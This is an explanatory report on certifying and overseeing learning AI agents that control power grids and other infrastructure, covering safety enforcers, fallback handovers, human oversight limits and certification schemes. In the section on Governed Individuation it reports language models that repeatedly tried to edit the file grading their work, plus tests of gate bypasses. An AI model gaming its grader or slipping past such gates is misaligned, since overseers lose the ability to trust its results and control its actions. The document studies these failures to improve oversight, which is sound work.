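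Knight Capital, then one of the largest US share traders, had such a limit in name, but it blocked nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the company describes the failure. In July 2012, a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On August 1, old code on that server began sending unintended orders. In 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

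An internal system had sent 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account that collected the unwanted shares, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop an order. The account ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares bought and $3.15 billion sold short. At the average pace at which these positions grew, an automatic check against the limit would have halted trading within about a second. The rule had been in force for a year, but Knight paid a $12 million fine only afterwards. A grid regulator that required limits would therefore also need someone to propose forbidden commands and confirm that the enforcer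 blocks them.

The comparison is limited in an important way, because rejecting an order normally leaves a trader no worse off than before, whereas rejecting a switching command may leave a line overloaded.

### Whether only the enforcer needs certifying

Enforcement appears to remove the need for weekly certification. Hobbs and colleagues argue that checking the enforcer doesn't get harder as the agent becomes more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the check when the agent changes. A certifier could examine one fixed mechanism instead of 52 models a year. As long as the enforcer doesn't learn, this approach would also fit the EU Machinery Regulation's requirement that learning stay within limits the manufacturer sets.

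The same paper adds that enforcement doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the agent. In Malik's test after a lost line, the shield blocked the single-level agent about once every seven steps and the two-level agent once every 800. If an enforcer failed on one in 1,000 of the occasions when it had to act, then at 105,000 decisions a year, an agent as poor as the single-level one would get about 16 dangerous commands past it each year. One as good as the two-level agent would get one past it roughly every eight years. Both figures are too high for ordinary service because the blocking rates come from a stressed grid, but the ratio between them shows how much safety depends on the agent. A retrained version that needs blocking more often makes the grid less safe even though the certified enforcer hasn't changed.

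The enforcer also depends on a correctly drawn envelope. A line that can carry 100 MW on a cold day may carry only 85 MW on a hot, still one. If the envelope covers only line loading, the agent could keep every line within its limit while voltage falls dangerously low. The enforcer can also cause harm itself. If a crew is repairing line 9, the enforcer must never close that line to relieve another. The designers of the F-16 system ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions for this sort of reason, and blocked the system from acting during aerial refuelling.

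An envelope that is too tight is also dangerous, because control room staff might switch off an enforcer that keeps rejecting sensible commands. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch off the F-16 system after a single unnecessary recovery.

Even a perfect envelope can fail if the sensors are faulty. If the agent and the enforcer read the same meter and it is stuck at 90 MW, both will treat an overloaded line as safe. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that every component is still sending signals and that readings fall within a reasonable range. A stuck meter passes both checks, so the enforcer should have separate meters for the most important lines. It can also compare the power entering each substation with the power leaving it.

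The enforcer also needs a sufficiently accurate model of the grid. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantees, like those of a formal proof, fail when the real system differs significantly from the model. Su and colleagues add that shields with fixed rules may need frequent redesign as the grid changes. The enforcer's certificate can therefore go out of date too. It should last longer than the agent's, because adding a known customer to a grid model is routine engineering work that a second engineer can check, unlike retraining a neural network.

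The enforcer has to calculate a safe change to the agent's command in time. *Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that finding the smallest safe change can be a nonconvex problem, so a solver may be slow or settle on a poor answer. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) adds that solving time and communication delays prevent a real filter from acting continuously. There is plenty of time if the agent decides every five minutes, but there may not be in emergency control, which needs a response within 100 to 300 milliseconds according to Su and colleagues. If the deadline passes without an answer, the enforcer should treat the command as unsafe.

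All of these designs also depend on a safe action being available. Suppose a storm takes out a line and pushes another from 90 MW to 108 MW, above its limit of 100 MW. The agent can bring the flow down to 103 MW but no lower. An enforcer that rejects anything above 100 MW would block this and leave the line at 108 MW. The filter's condition works better here if engineers also apply it outside the envelope. The margin is now −8 MW, so with γ at 0.5 the next margin must be at least −4 MW. The filter would accept 103 MW, because that more than halves the overload. If every available action made things worse, the enforcer would need a ranking of harms, such as whether to disconnect a district before losing a transformer, which engineers and the regulator would have to settle in advance.

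Whether a regulator should certify only the enforcer is a separate policy choice. Even if it did, the operator would still need to test each new version of the agent and count how often the enforcer stops it.

### Several agents on one line

Three agents, each with a working filter, can still overload a line together. The line again carries 90 MW, with a limit of 100 MW and γ at 0.5. One agent belongs to the grid company, another controls home batteries and a third manages charging at a bus depot. Each filter allows its own agent to add 5 MW, because its calculation doesn't include what the other agents might add. If all three add 5 MW at once, the flow reaches 105 MW. Each log would still show that its agent stayed within its own limit.

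Cooperation can also fail in a less obvious way, when one agent's filter blocks an action that another agent's filter had assumed would happen. Suppose the grid agent plans to add 8 MW to a line and predicts that the home batteries will take 5 MW off it. Its filter approves the action because the line would end up at 93 MW. The battery agent's filter then blocks the batteries because of a problem elsewhere, and the line ends up at 98 MW.

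The simplest remedy is to divide the margin in advance. If each agent may add only a third of the permitted 5 MW, about 1.7 MW, the total can't exceed 95 MW. This needs no communication during operation, but it wastes capacity whenever an agent doesn't need its share, and it fails if there is a fourth agent that nobody counted. Agents could instead reserve capacity from a coordinator before acting. This wastes less, but each agent would need a fixed share to fall back on when the coordinator or the network fails.

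Agents could also take turns, so that each sees the result of the previous action before choosing its own. With three agents and five-minute steps, each would act only once every 15 minutes, which is too slow when demand is rising fast. The most thorough arrangement is a single enforcer that checks all the commands together. It makes the best use of the line, but it is a single point of failure, and the battery company and the bus depot would have to let the grid company alter their commands.

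Malik leaves control by several agents to future work, so there is little evidence yet about which arrangement performs best on a grid. The trading rules are only a partial model, because the US limits apply to a broker's total exposure across all its orders, which solves the problem within one company but not between companies. Exchanges deal with the problem between companies by pausing trading when prices move too far. A grid company's relays play a similar role, but they can spread a blackout, so the company needs a shared limit that takes effect well before they do. It could write this limit into the connection agreement of any customer whose equipment can move more than a few megawatts at once, and count aggregated small devices as one.

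## Stopping the agent and falling back to other controls

An enforcer may have no safe commands left to allow, or a shift supervisor may stop trusting the agent. In both cases the agent has to stop, and the danger depends on how long the plant can run safely without the agent's commands.

### Systems that can stop and systems that must keep running

Engineers call a system fail-safe if stopping it makes it safe, and fail-operational if it has to keep working after a fault. A machine tool is fail-safe. If its software misbehaves, a guard switch cuts the power and the owner loses a workpiece. A power grid, a water supply or an aircraft in flight has to be fail-operational, so an automatic or manual fallback controller must take over when the software misbehaves.

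The time available for taking over varies enormously. When generation on a power grid falls short of demand by ΔP, the frequency starts to fall at

ΔP·f₀ / (2·H·S) hertz per second,

where f₀ is the normal frequency, S is the total capacity of the running generators, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply that capacity. Suppose a 50-hertz grid has 10,000 MW of generators running, H is 5 seconds and the shortfall is 200 MW. The frequency falls by 0.1 hertz per second. Grid companies in continental Europe start disconnecting customers automatically at about 49 hertz, so an agent that controlled frequency would need a replacement within ten seconds. By contrast, a water tower that holds 6,000 cubic metres and supplies 500 an hour gives staff 12 hours to restart the pumps.

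The hypothetical grid agent is somewhere in between, because it is safe to switch off at some hours but not at others. If it stops, every switch stays where it is, and on a mild afternoon the grid may run for hours without trouble. But if the load on a busy line is rising towards its limit, the dispatchers may have only ten minutes to respond.

Switching a system off can also create work for another controller. Just after a nuclear reactor shuts down, its fuel still gives off about 6% to 7% of the heat it produced at full power, and operators have to keep cooling it for days.

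### What a handover rule has to specify

A rule that requires only "a fallback" is almost impossible to enforce, because an inspector needs to know what triggers the handover, how long it may take, what information passes to the fallback controller, and how often staff rehearse the handover.

| Term | Too vague to check | Checkable version for the grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "If the agent becomes unreliable" | No answer within 60 seconds, a measurement outside the tested range, three blocked commands in an hour, or the shift supervisor's decision |
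| Time allowed | "Promptly" | Automatic fallback in control within 10 seconds, and a dispatcher ready to take over within 10 minutes |
| State handed over | "All relevant information" | Switch positions, battery charge, lines under repair, and commands sent but not yet carried out |
| Rehearsal | "Regularly" | Automatic takeover every month, and manual operation by each shift crew every quarter |

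A sensitive trigger catches more faults but also causes more unnecessary handovers. If it goes off wrongly once in 1,000 decisions, the grid company will have about 105 false handovers a year. If the agent really needs stopping four times a year, about 96% of handovers will be unnecessary, and staff may start to ignore them. The trigger should also depend on how good the fallback is. If an agent has begun to overload one line a week, replacing it with a controller that overloads three makes the grid less safe.

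The more time a company allows for a dispatcher to respond, the less of each line's capacity it can use. In the earlier example of a 100 MW line whose load rises by 3 MW every five minutes, the fallback had to take over at 94 MW. If a dispatcher first needs ten minutes to understand the situation, the load will rise by 12 MW before the generator helps, so the handover must start at 88 MW. If the dispatcher needs 25 minutes, it must start at 79 MW, and a company that assumed ten minutes without measuring would start the handover 9 MW too late.

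Unfinished commands are the easiest part of the state to forget. If the agent has commanded a battery to discharge for an hour and the fallback controller has no record of it, the controller may start a generator for the same purpose and overload a different line. The agent may also have left the switches in an arrangement that no dispatcher has worked with. If people are the fallback, the company should limit the agent to arrangements they can operate.

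### The December 2025 guidance

The most detailed official advice on this subject is the guidance on AI in operational technology that CISA published in December 2025 with two other US agencies and agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is voluntary, and the agencies organise their advice under four principles:

- Understand AI. Operators should learn how AI can fail and train staff to check its output by other means, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.
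- Consider whether AI suits the task. An established tool may do the job with less risk. Where a vendor builds AI into a product, the operator should control when its features can be turned off.
- Establish governance and assurance. Companies should assign responsibilities, test on equipment that isn't running the plant, and set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems.
- Embed oversight and failsafe practices. Companies should monitor and log the AI, and include ways to bypass or replace it in their safety and incident procedures.

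The agencies' most important advice for a learning agent is to limit its active control of infrastructure "without a human in the loop", for reasons of safety and delay. They don't prohibit such control or say how much is acceptable. In its press release on the guidance, NSA (2025) recommended human involvement in "critical decisions", which is easier to apply. On that reading, the grid agent could adjust battery charging alone but would need approval to open a major line. The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology.

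CISA and its partners also warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. This is a serious difficulty for their own advice, since operators can't correct a problem they don't know about. They therefore recommend adding points at which a person has to intervene, triggered by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state. They also want every process that uses AI to have a way to revert to traditional automation or manual control.

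They leave the thresholds to each company, which is reasonable because a safe pressure in one plant may be dangerous in another. But both their worked examples concern predictive maintenance, and in one the AI can only read data. A false prediction there might lead a company to replace a generator part too early. A company whose agent can open power lines gets little help with choosing a threshold or deciding what should happen in the minutes after the agent crosses it.

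### Whether a person can oversee the agent

Human oversight protects a plant only if the person sees the problem, understands it, has time to act, and has the authority and skill to act well. The table compares the grid agent with a controller that issues a command every ten milliseconds.

| Condition | Grid agent, one decision every five minutes | Controller that acts every ten milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
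| See the problem | Possible if the alarms work and identify the agent's commands | A person sees only a summary of 6,000 commands a minute |
| Understand it | Possible for some decisions | Impossible for individual commands |
| Have time to act | Often enough before the next decision, but too little to stop the current one unless the company delays it | The controller issues about 20 commands during a fast human reaction of 200 milliseconds |
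| Have authority and skill | Depends on the company's rules and training | A person may switch the controller off but can't do its job by hand |

A person can choose when to use the faster controller and what limits to set, but only an automatic fallback can replace it in time. Calling a person who watches its screen "the human in the loop" would be misleading.

People can miss even slow events. On August 14, 2003, alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. A joint US and Canadian task force found that operators didn't realise this for more than an hour, during which three major lines went out of service. The operators had hours to act but saw no warning on their screens. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people.

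Rare failures are also hard to notice because dispatchers seldom see one. The grid agent makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift. If one in 100,000 is dangerous, the company will have about one a year, and each of its five shift crews will see one every five years on average. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Giving each decision three minutes of attention would take a dispatcher almost five hours of the shift.

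Understanding the agent's actions is even harder when it is usually right. The valve movements that surprised operators at Yokkaichi turned out to be harmless, so surprise alone is a poor reason to intervene. CISA and its partners suggest explanation tools but consider their adequacy for operational technology an open question. A simple forecast of how much power each line will carry after the command, calculated by software separate from the agent, may help a dispatcher more.

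Suppose in the hypothetical December outage the relays allow line 7 to stay overloaded for three minutes before they disconnect it. A dispatcher who sees immediately that the agent opened line 12 can close it in time, but one who first spends four minutes looking for a fault on line 7 would be too late. The company could hold each switching command for a minute so that dispatchers can cancel it. But a genuine overload would then last a minute longer, and a command would still go through if the dispatcher was too busy to cancel it.

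### Automation bias and the loss of manual skill

People often trust an automatic aid too much, a tendency called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and some without. Students with the computer missed about 41% of the events it failed to point out, while students without it missed about 3% of those events. Some students also followed the computer's wrong advice even though correct instruments in front of them contradicted it.

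Grid dispatchers have more experience than students in a laboratory, but experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions can't prevent it. A warning on the dispatcher's screen not to rely on the agent will therefore probably do very little.

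Skills also fade when people stop using them. Before the agent at Yokkaichi took over, operators adjusted the column's valves about every 15 minutes, or roughly 35,000 times a year. They can't get that much practice now, and someone who joined after 2022 may never have done the job by hand outside an exercise. CISA and its partners list the loss of manual skills among the risks of AI, and one reason they give for involving people in decisions is that it gives them practice.

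*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to handle the controls, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position and recognising a failed instrument. A dispatcher may likewise remember how to open a line but forget how to work out which one to open.

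Handovers also tend to come at difficult moments, because the conditions that make the automation fail make the job harder for people too. On June 1, 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the crew to fly manually with faulty speed readings. They stalled the aircraft without realising it, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

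### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, and interpret, ignore or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

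These duties match most of the conditions for useful oversight. Their main weakness is that Article 14 sets no test of whether a person can respond before harm occurs. It does tie the oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, which should rule out a purely nominal supervisor for a ten-millisecond controller. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the research suggests that awareness alone doesn't protect them from it.

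The stop button suits a machine tool better than a grid, because halting the grid agent isn't always safe. A developer can therefore comply fully only by providing another controller. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but only as one way developers may make a system robust. Neither article specifies how long a handover may take or how often anyone must practise it. A national authority could still ask for this information as evidence that oversight is effective.

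### Evidence on manual operation

Manual control of a grid can work. On December 23, 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews went to the substations and restored power by hand within several hours. The companies had equipment that people could operate on site and enough staff who knew how to use it.

Many industrial companies don't know whether they could do the same. *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) presents the ninth annual industrial security survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. According to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack, but their engineers aren’t so* (2026), only 15% of the 696 practitioners surveyed said their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without central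 SCADA or distributed control systems. Another 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know.

Security chiefs were much more confident. All of those who answered expected their plants to keep running if attackers compromised the company's office computers: 38% expected to run indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% to manage temporarily by hand. The contrast is less stark than it looks, because the chiefs could assume that the plant's own control systems still worked, and "temporarily" could mean less than 48 hours. The sample of chiefs was also smaller.

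The evidence on practice is more worrying. The chiefs said their discussion exercises required office IT security staff in 83% of cases, but plant managers and frontline engineers and operators in only 58%. Among all respondents, 29% tested their resilience plans every year, and 68% said losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response or create severe risk. In 2023, the SANS Institute reported that 56% of organisations had an exercised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity. The figures don't show a decline because the survey questions were different. Even a company with a plan may be unable to follow it for two days.

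All these figures are self-assessments, and none measures readiness to take over from a learning agent. A separate SANS survey on AI comes closer. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a* (2026) reports that 37% of organisations were using or piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Of the AI deployments in operation, 26% could write data or commands back to control systems, mostly through a cloud connection, and respondents weren't sure whether another 26% could. A company that doesn't know whether its AI can send commands can't have a credible plan for operating without those commands.

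### CI Fortify and running in isolation

CISA launched CI Fortify on May 5, 2026, to prepare critical infrastructure operators for a geopolitical crisis. According to POWER magazine, operators should assume that attackers already have some access to their control networks and that outside help may not come. The initiative has two aims, isolation and recovery. TechTarget's *CISA launches critical infrastructure cyber resilience initiative* quotes CISA's definition of isolation, which includes disconnecting from third parties in advance and operating without reliable telecommunications, internet or vendors. Operators should be able to run safely this way "for weeks to months". Recovery covers documenting systems, backing up files, and practising how to replace equipment or switch to manual control in case isolation fails.

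In July 2026, CISA and allied agencies followed with a guide to isolation. It recommends building dedicated isolation points into operational technology (Plumb, 2026, *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*).

A site's own SCADA system can keep working during isolation, so operators don't necessarily have to run the site manually. But isolation would immediately cut off an agent that runs in the cloud. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* advises operators to plan for losing cloud tools, remote monitoring and vendor support all at once. If the agent fails then, the people who would normally help might be unreachable.

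An agent running on the grid company's own computers could continue, but not under the conditions in which the company tested it. It would lose outside weather forecasts, and after eight weeks it would have missed eight Sunday updates. The company has to decide beforehand whether the agent may still act without those forecasts. It should also check for less obvious connections. According to POWER, CISA warns that operators may need a licensing server or a business network to restore their systems. Most utilities assume they are more isolated than they are, according to the same article, whose writer works for a security company.

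### Why an unused fallback may not work

A fallback controller can break without anyone noticing, because nobody depends on it from day to day. Suppose hidden faults appear at an average rate of λ a year, and staff find them only by testing every T years, then repair them immediately. The chance that the fallback is broken when needed averages about λ·T/2, provided λ·T is small. With an average of one hidden fault every ten years, this chance is about 0.4% with monthly tests and about 5% with yearly tests. If nobody ever tests the fallback, the chance that it is broken after four years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%.

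The fallback controller can also go out of date while working exactly as built. The data centre that connected in August changed the grid for both the agent and the fallback. If engineers retrain the agent but forget to update the fallback's settings, the fallback will still be designed for the grid as it was before the data centre connected.

Rehearsals are a slow way to gather evidence that a fallback works. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the chance that a method will work next time when its past trials are the only evidence. Under this formula, an untried fallback has a 50% chance of working, and one that has worked all 12 times has a 93% chance of working again. To be 95% confident that the fallback fails less than once in ten handovers, the company needs 29 successes in a row, which would take almost two and a half years of monthly rehearsals. Successes by one crew are also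 weak evidence about another. If five crews share 12 rehearsals a year, each gets only two or three.

At a CISA event on September 21, 2026, the agency's industrial control specialist Matthew Rogers said that "if you haven't tested it, you don't really know if it's going to work", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. He added that short, isolated tests can suggest a plan works when only a test of the whole system would settle it, though he thought companies could start small. The SANS Institute advises testing at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026).

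Switching off the grid agent for a full test on a cold, windless evening could cause the outage that the fallback should prevent. The company can instead run the live grid by hand on mild days and rehearse difficult evenings in a simulator, starting from switch positions the agent has actually produced. It should time each takeover and use the slowest result, not the average, to set the point at which handovers begin. A regulator could make the agent's permission to act depend on these rehearsals. If a crew's rehearsal were overdue, the agent could only advise during that crew's shifts, and the crew would get some practice by entering the commands itself.

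## What could be certified instead of a fixed model

If the agent may act only while a crew's rehearsals are up to date, its permission depends on how the company runs it rather than on which version of the model is in service. Regulators could go further and certify something that stays the same, or changes slowly, while the model learns. The table applies five candidates for certification to the hypothetical grid agent.

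| What the authority certifies | Evidence it needs | What ends the approval | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary: the enforcer and the commands the agent may send | Tests with forbidden commands, and checks of the grid model | An unapproved change to the enforcer or its limits, or a grid model that no longer fits | A permitted command does harm that no limit covers |
| Release process: training, testing and rollback | Records of past releases, and faulty versions planted to see if the tests catch them | A skipped step, or a bad version that passes every test | A fault appears only in conditions that no test includes |
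| Developer: its staff, methods and safety record | Audits, incident history and interviews with engineers | A takeover, the loss of key staff or a concealed incident | A good developer releases a bad version |
| Safety argument: written claims about the agent, linked to operating data | Monitoring that shows the assumptions still hold | An assumption fails and nobody repairs the argument in time | The argument depends on an assumption that nobody wrote down |
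| Temporary permission: batteries first, then one district, then the whole grid | Service without failures, and a low rate of near misses, at each stage | The expiry date, or too many near misses | A rare event occurs for the first time after the permission has widened |

### A fixed boundary around a changing agent

*Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying the limits on what an agent may do. Before the agent starts, its operator writes down its task, the actions it must never take and the most authority it may have. Software turns this document into a digest, a short code that changes if the text changes. Anyone can recompute the digest when the agent starts and compare it with the certified one. The document doesn't include the agent's parameters, memory or skills, so the agent can keep learning without changing the digest.

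A gate then checks each action by its effect. If the agent labels an edit "update value" but the edit would overwrite a protected file, the gate blocks it. Only the operator can widen the agent's authority, and this requires signing a new document, which produces a new digest. The agent may tighten its own limits without a signature.

The main theorem limits the chance that the agent ever exceeds its authority in a run of n checks:

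chance ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

δ_A(n) is the chance that the gate underestimates the effect of at least one action, δ_impl is the chance that something bypasses the gate, and δ_hash is the chance that someone passes off a forged document as the original. Nothing in the formula measures what the agent has learned, so the limit would still hold if the agent learned a completely wrong rule about what its operator wants.

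The theorem assumes that the learning parts of the agent can't write to the document, the signatures or the gate. It also requires a gate that rarely underestimates an effect, and Qin and colleagues say they have not solved how to build one for an unrestricted set of actions. δ_A is also hard to measure because it has to cover the worst actions the agent might learn to propose. An error rate measured on last year's proposals could be too low for this year's agent.

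They tested the gate on two small language models that had to repair faulty software. Without the gate, each model tried to edit the file that graded its work in all 12 runs of its hardest task, and in 27% of all runs for one model and 31% for the other. With the gate, neither model carried out a forbidden action. The team also made 32 attempts to get past several kinds of gate. A list of forbidden names let through 75% of them, and a check of where each file path led let through 25%. A check that also followed which file the program opened let through none. Even if the 32 attempts were a random sample of possible attacks, which they weren't, blocking all of them would be consistent with a miss rate of up to about 9%.

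In another test, relevant to silent updates, they gave two leading models from different companies 24 multiple-choice questions about safe conduct, and both chose the approved answer every time. A certifier who relied on those questions would not notice if a vendor replaced one model with the other. The digest wouldn't reveal the replacement either, because it leaves the model out by design.

All of this work involved files, where software can directly detect which file an action changes. The effect of opening a power line depends on flows across the whole grid, so the gate would need an accurate grid model, as any other enforcer does. Qin and colleagues exclude physical consequences from their claims.

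### Why unchanged authority can become unsafe

The grid agent had authority to open line 12 in January and still had it in December, when opening the line cut off 40,000 customers. The digest would have been identical on both dates. The theorem shows that learning can't give the agent new powers, but the agent caused this harm with a power it already had.

In *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, Marín and Chaudhary (2026) argue that a fully authorised agent can become unsafe as its behaviour drifts. They give the example of a payment agent that makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. Each transfer looks normal, but together they may be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold. They propose estimating the risk that is missed when actions are checked one at a time, and allowing an action only when the evidence in its favour exceeds that estimate by a margin. They have built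 the software but have not yet measured how well it works.

The operator could instead write narrower permissions. For example, "may open line 12" could become "may open line 12 when line 7 has at least 30 MW to spare". That condition would probably have prevented the December outage, but the boundary would then depend on measurements and on engineers anticipating the danger. An authority that certifies the boundary would therefore have to examine the limits themselves, because the digest shows only that nobody has changed them.

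### Evidence before each consequential action

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes leaving the agent's reasoning unexamined and checking the facts behind each consequential action. He compares this with medicine, where a doctor who prescribes a controlled drug needs a valid licence and a check for dangerous interactions, however good the doctor's reasoning. Under his scheme, the grid agent would open a line in four steps:

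1. The agent declares that it wants to open line 12 and receives a unique number for that request.
2. It collects signed statements from independent systems. A power-flow calculator confirms that no other line would overload, and the maintenance register confirms that no crew is at work there. Each statement carries the request number and an expiry time.
3. A central program checks the signatures, numbers and times, then applies a fixed rule to the facts. It refuses the request if anything is missing.
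4. If the rule allows the action, the program carries it out, or gives the agent a permit for that action only. It records the decision in a log that reveals later changes.

The agent can't forge a statement because it doesn't have the other systems' signing keys. This would have stopped the December command if the calculator had predicted the overload on line 7, but a digest of the agent's permissions would have given the grid company no information about line 7 that evening.

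Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges the limits of his scheme. A signature proves who made a statement but not that the statement is true. The facts can change before the statement expires, and an agent could reach a harmful result through a series of actions that each pass. Someone also has to decide which actions are consequential. On a grid, the statements may be less independent than they look, because three systems that read the same stuck meter would sign the same wrong reading. He illustrates the scheme with software releases and prescriptions, and has published a proof of concept but no trial on physical equipment.

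### The release process and the developer

An authority that certifies the release process examines how the developer makes new versions, much as vehicle authorities certify a carmaker's system for updates. Past releases are weak evidence, so the authority could also secretly add deliberately faulty versions to those awaiting testing. If the test team caught all 50 of them, the authority could be 95% confident that the team misses fewer than about 6% of similar faults. This method is limited to the kinds of fault that people can think of.

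In aviation, EASA worked with the Swiss company Daedalean on ways to assure the process by which a neural network learns, publishing reports in 2020 and 2021. The work contributed to EASA's machine learning guidance but dealt with networks that stop learning before approval. A process certificate for online learning would have to cover the learning rule itself.

A regulator could also certify the developer. In 2017 the FDA began a pilot with nine companies, including Apple and Roche, to see whether it could assess a software developer once and then require less evidence about each product. It ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such a scheme would need new legislation.

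One audit of the developer could cover 52 versions of the grid agent. But such an audit is a poor guide to any particular version, and a company's competence can decline slowly after its best engineers leave. A developer's certificate is more useful for deciding who may apply for a permission than for deciding what the agent may do.

### Safety arguments that follow the system

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, suggested in *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007) that systems which adapt in service might receive part of their certification in service too. Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, explains how. He starts from an assurance case, also called a safety case, which sets out claims about a system, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two. Engineers can write parts of it in the form

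A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R,

which means that if assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, system S meets requirement R. Software can then check some of the assumptions while the system runs.

For the grid agent, A₁ might be that the training simulator includes every customer above 50 MW. This assumption would fail when the data centre connected. The agent might still be safe, but the company would know at once that its safety argument no longer held. Rushby accepts a range of responses to a failed assumption, from a log entry to an immediate repair.

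Some assumptions are impossible to check directly. In 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, pitched and climbed erratically because its software had restarted assuming that at most one accelerometer was faulty, when two were. A monitor can also do harm. In 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus were recovering from a loss of control when their displays went blank, because a check had flagged the aircraft's real roll rate as implausible and reset the system.

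The wording of a claim also matters, because monitoring can show whether the agent relieved an overload within ten minutes but can't show that it will "eventually" do so. Rushby wants monitoring to supplement the tests done before service, especially when a system has to cope with events that its designers didn't foresee.

Conditional safety certificates turn such assumptions into rules that software can evaluate. The engineers Schneider and Trapp developed them for machines that connect in combinations nobody has tested, such as a baler that controls the speed and steering of another manufacturer's tractor. Inspectors can't approve every pair, so they approve rules for each machine. A rule for the baler might be that it guarantees safe automatic driving if the tractor guarantees a certain standard of braking and a sensor is working. When a farmer connects the machines, software works out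 which guarantees hold and how much automation to allow.

A conditional certificate for the grid agent could have three levels:

| What the agent may do | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Switch lines and control batteries | Simulator includes every customer above 50 MW, forecast is less than an hour old, and crew's rehearsal is current |
| Control batteries only | Forecast is less than an hour old, and all measurements are within the tested range |
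| Advise only | None |

When the data centre connected, the agent would lose permission to switch lines immediately, without a meeting or an inspection. The method handles changes in the agent's surroundings well but is less suited to changes in the agent itself. Each rule relies on a guarantee that someone established beforehand, and retraining the agent could make the developer's January guarantee false even while every listed condition still holds.

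A dynamic safety case is broader, because engineers may revise the argument itself. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed it as a way to manage safety throughout a system's life. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) notes that, in the traditional view, an argument that needs updating after the system enters service was invalid from the start. That view gives a company a reason to leave a weak argument alone. In a dynamic case, revision is normal, and operational indicators show when it is due.

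Revising a safety case can take a lot of work. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* says that one change to a safety case can force many others, and that standards offer little advice on finding them. If the grid agent's case had 200 claims and each weekly version cast doubt on 20, engineers would have to do 1,040 claim reviews a year. Software could reopen those claims automatically, but someone would still have to judge whether the new evidence supports them. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, which applies dynamic safety cases to robots that work beside people, reports that practical applications remain scarce.

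### Permission that widens with experience

*Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes certifying pairs of uses and contexts, such as "deliver parcels" in "a suburb", and revising the list of certified pairs as evidence accumulates. Testing starts in a laboratory, then moves to closely supervised trials in deliberately difficult conditions, and then to monitored service. A system can also move back a stage. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, a 2023 textbook treatment, describes a process that ends and then starts again because the system's surroundings keep changing.

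One example is a delivery drone that must land wherever it is when it loses its radio connection, so it could land on a delivery robot. The designers first assume that the drone is as likely to regain a lost connection as to lose a working one. Under that assumption, the modelled drone completes its task without a collision at least 93% of the time. If trials show that the two chances differ, the designers recalculate. They might then allow flights only where the chance of losing the connection is at most 15% per step, which could permit suburbs but not the city centre. They might also add safe landing places on roofs, which would make the city acceptable, although the drone might wait a long time for a clear path. The drone exists only in a simple grid-shaped model, so the example shows how designers would make these decisions but doesn't establish that the decisions would be right.

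Bakirtzis and colleagues cite drug approval as evidence that staged permission can work, but the grid agent, unlike a drug, changes from one stage to the next.

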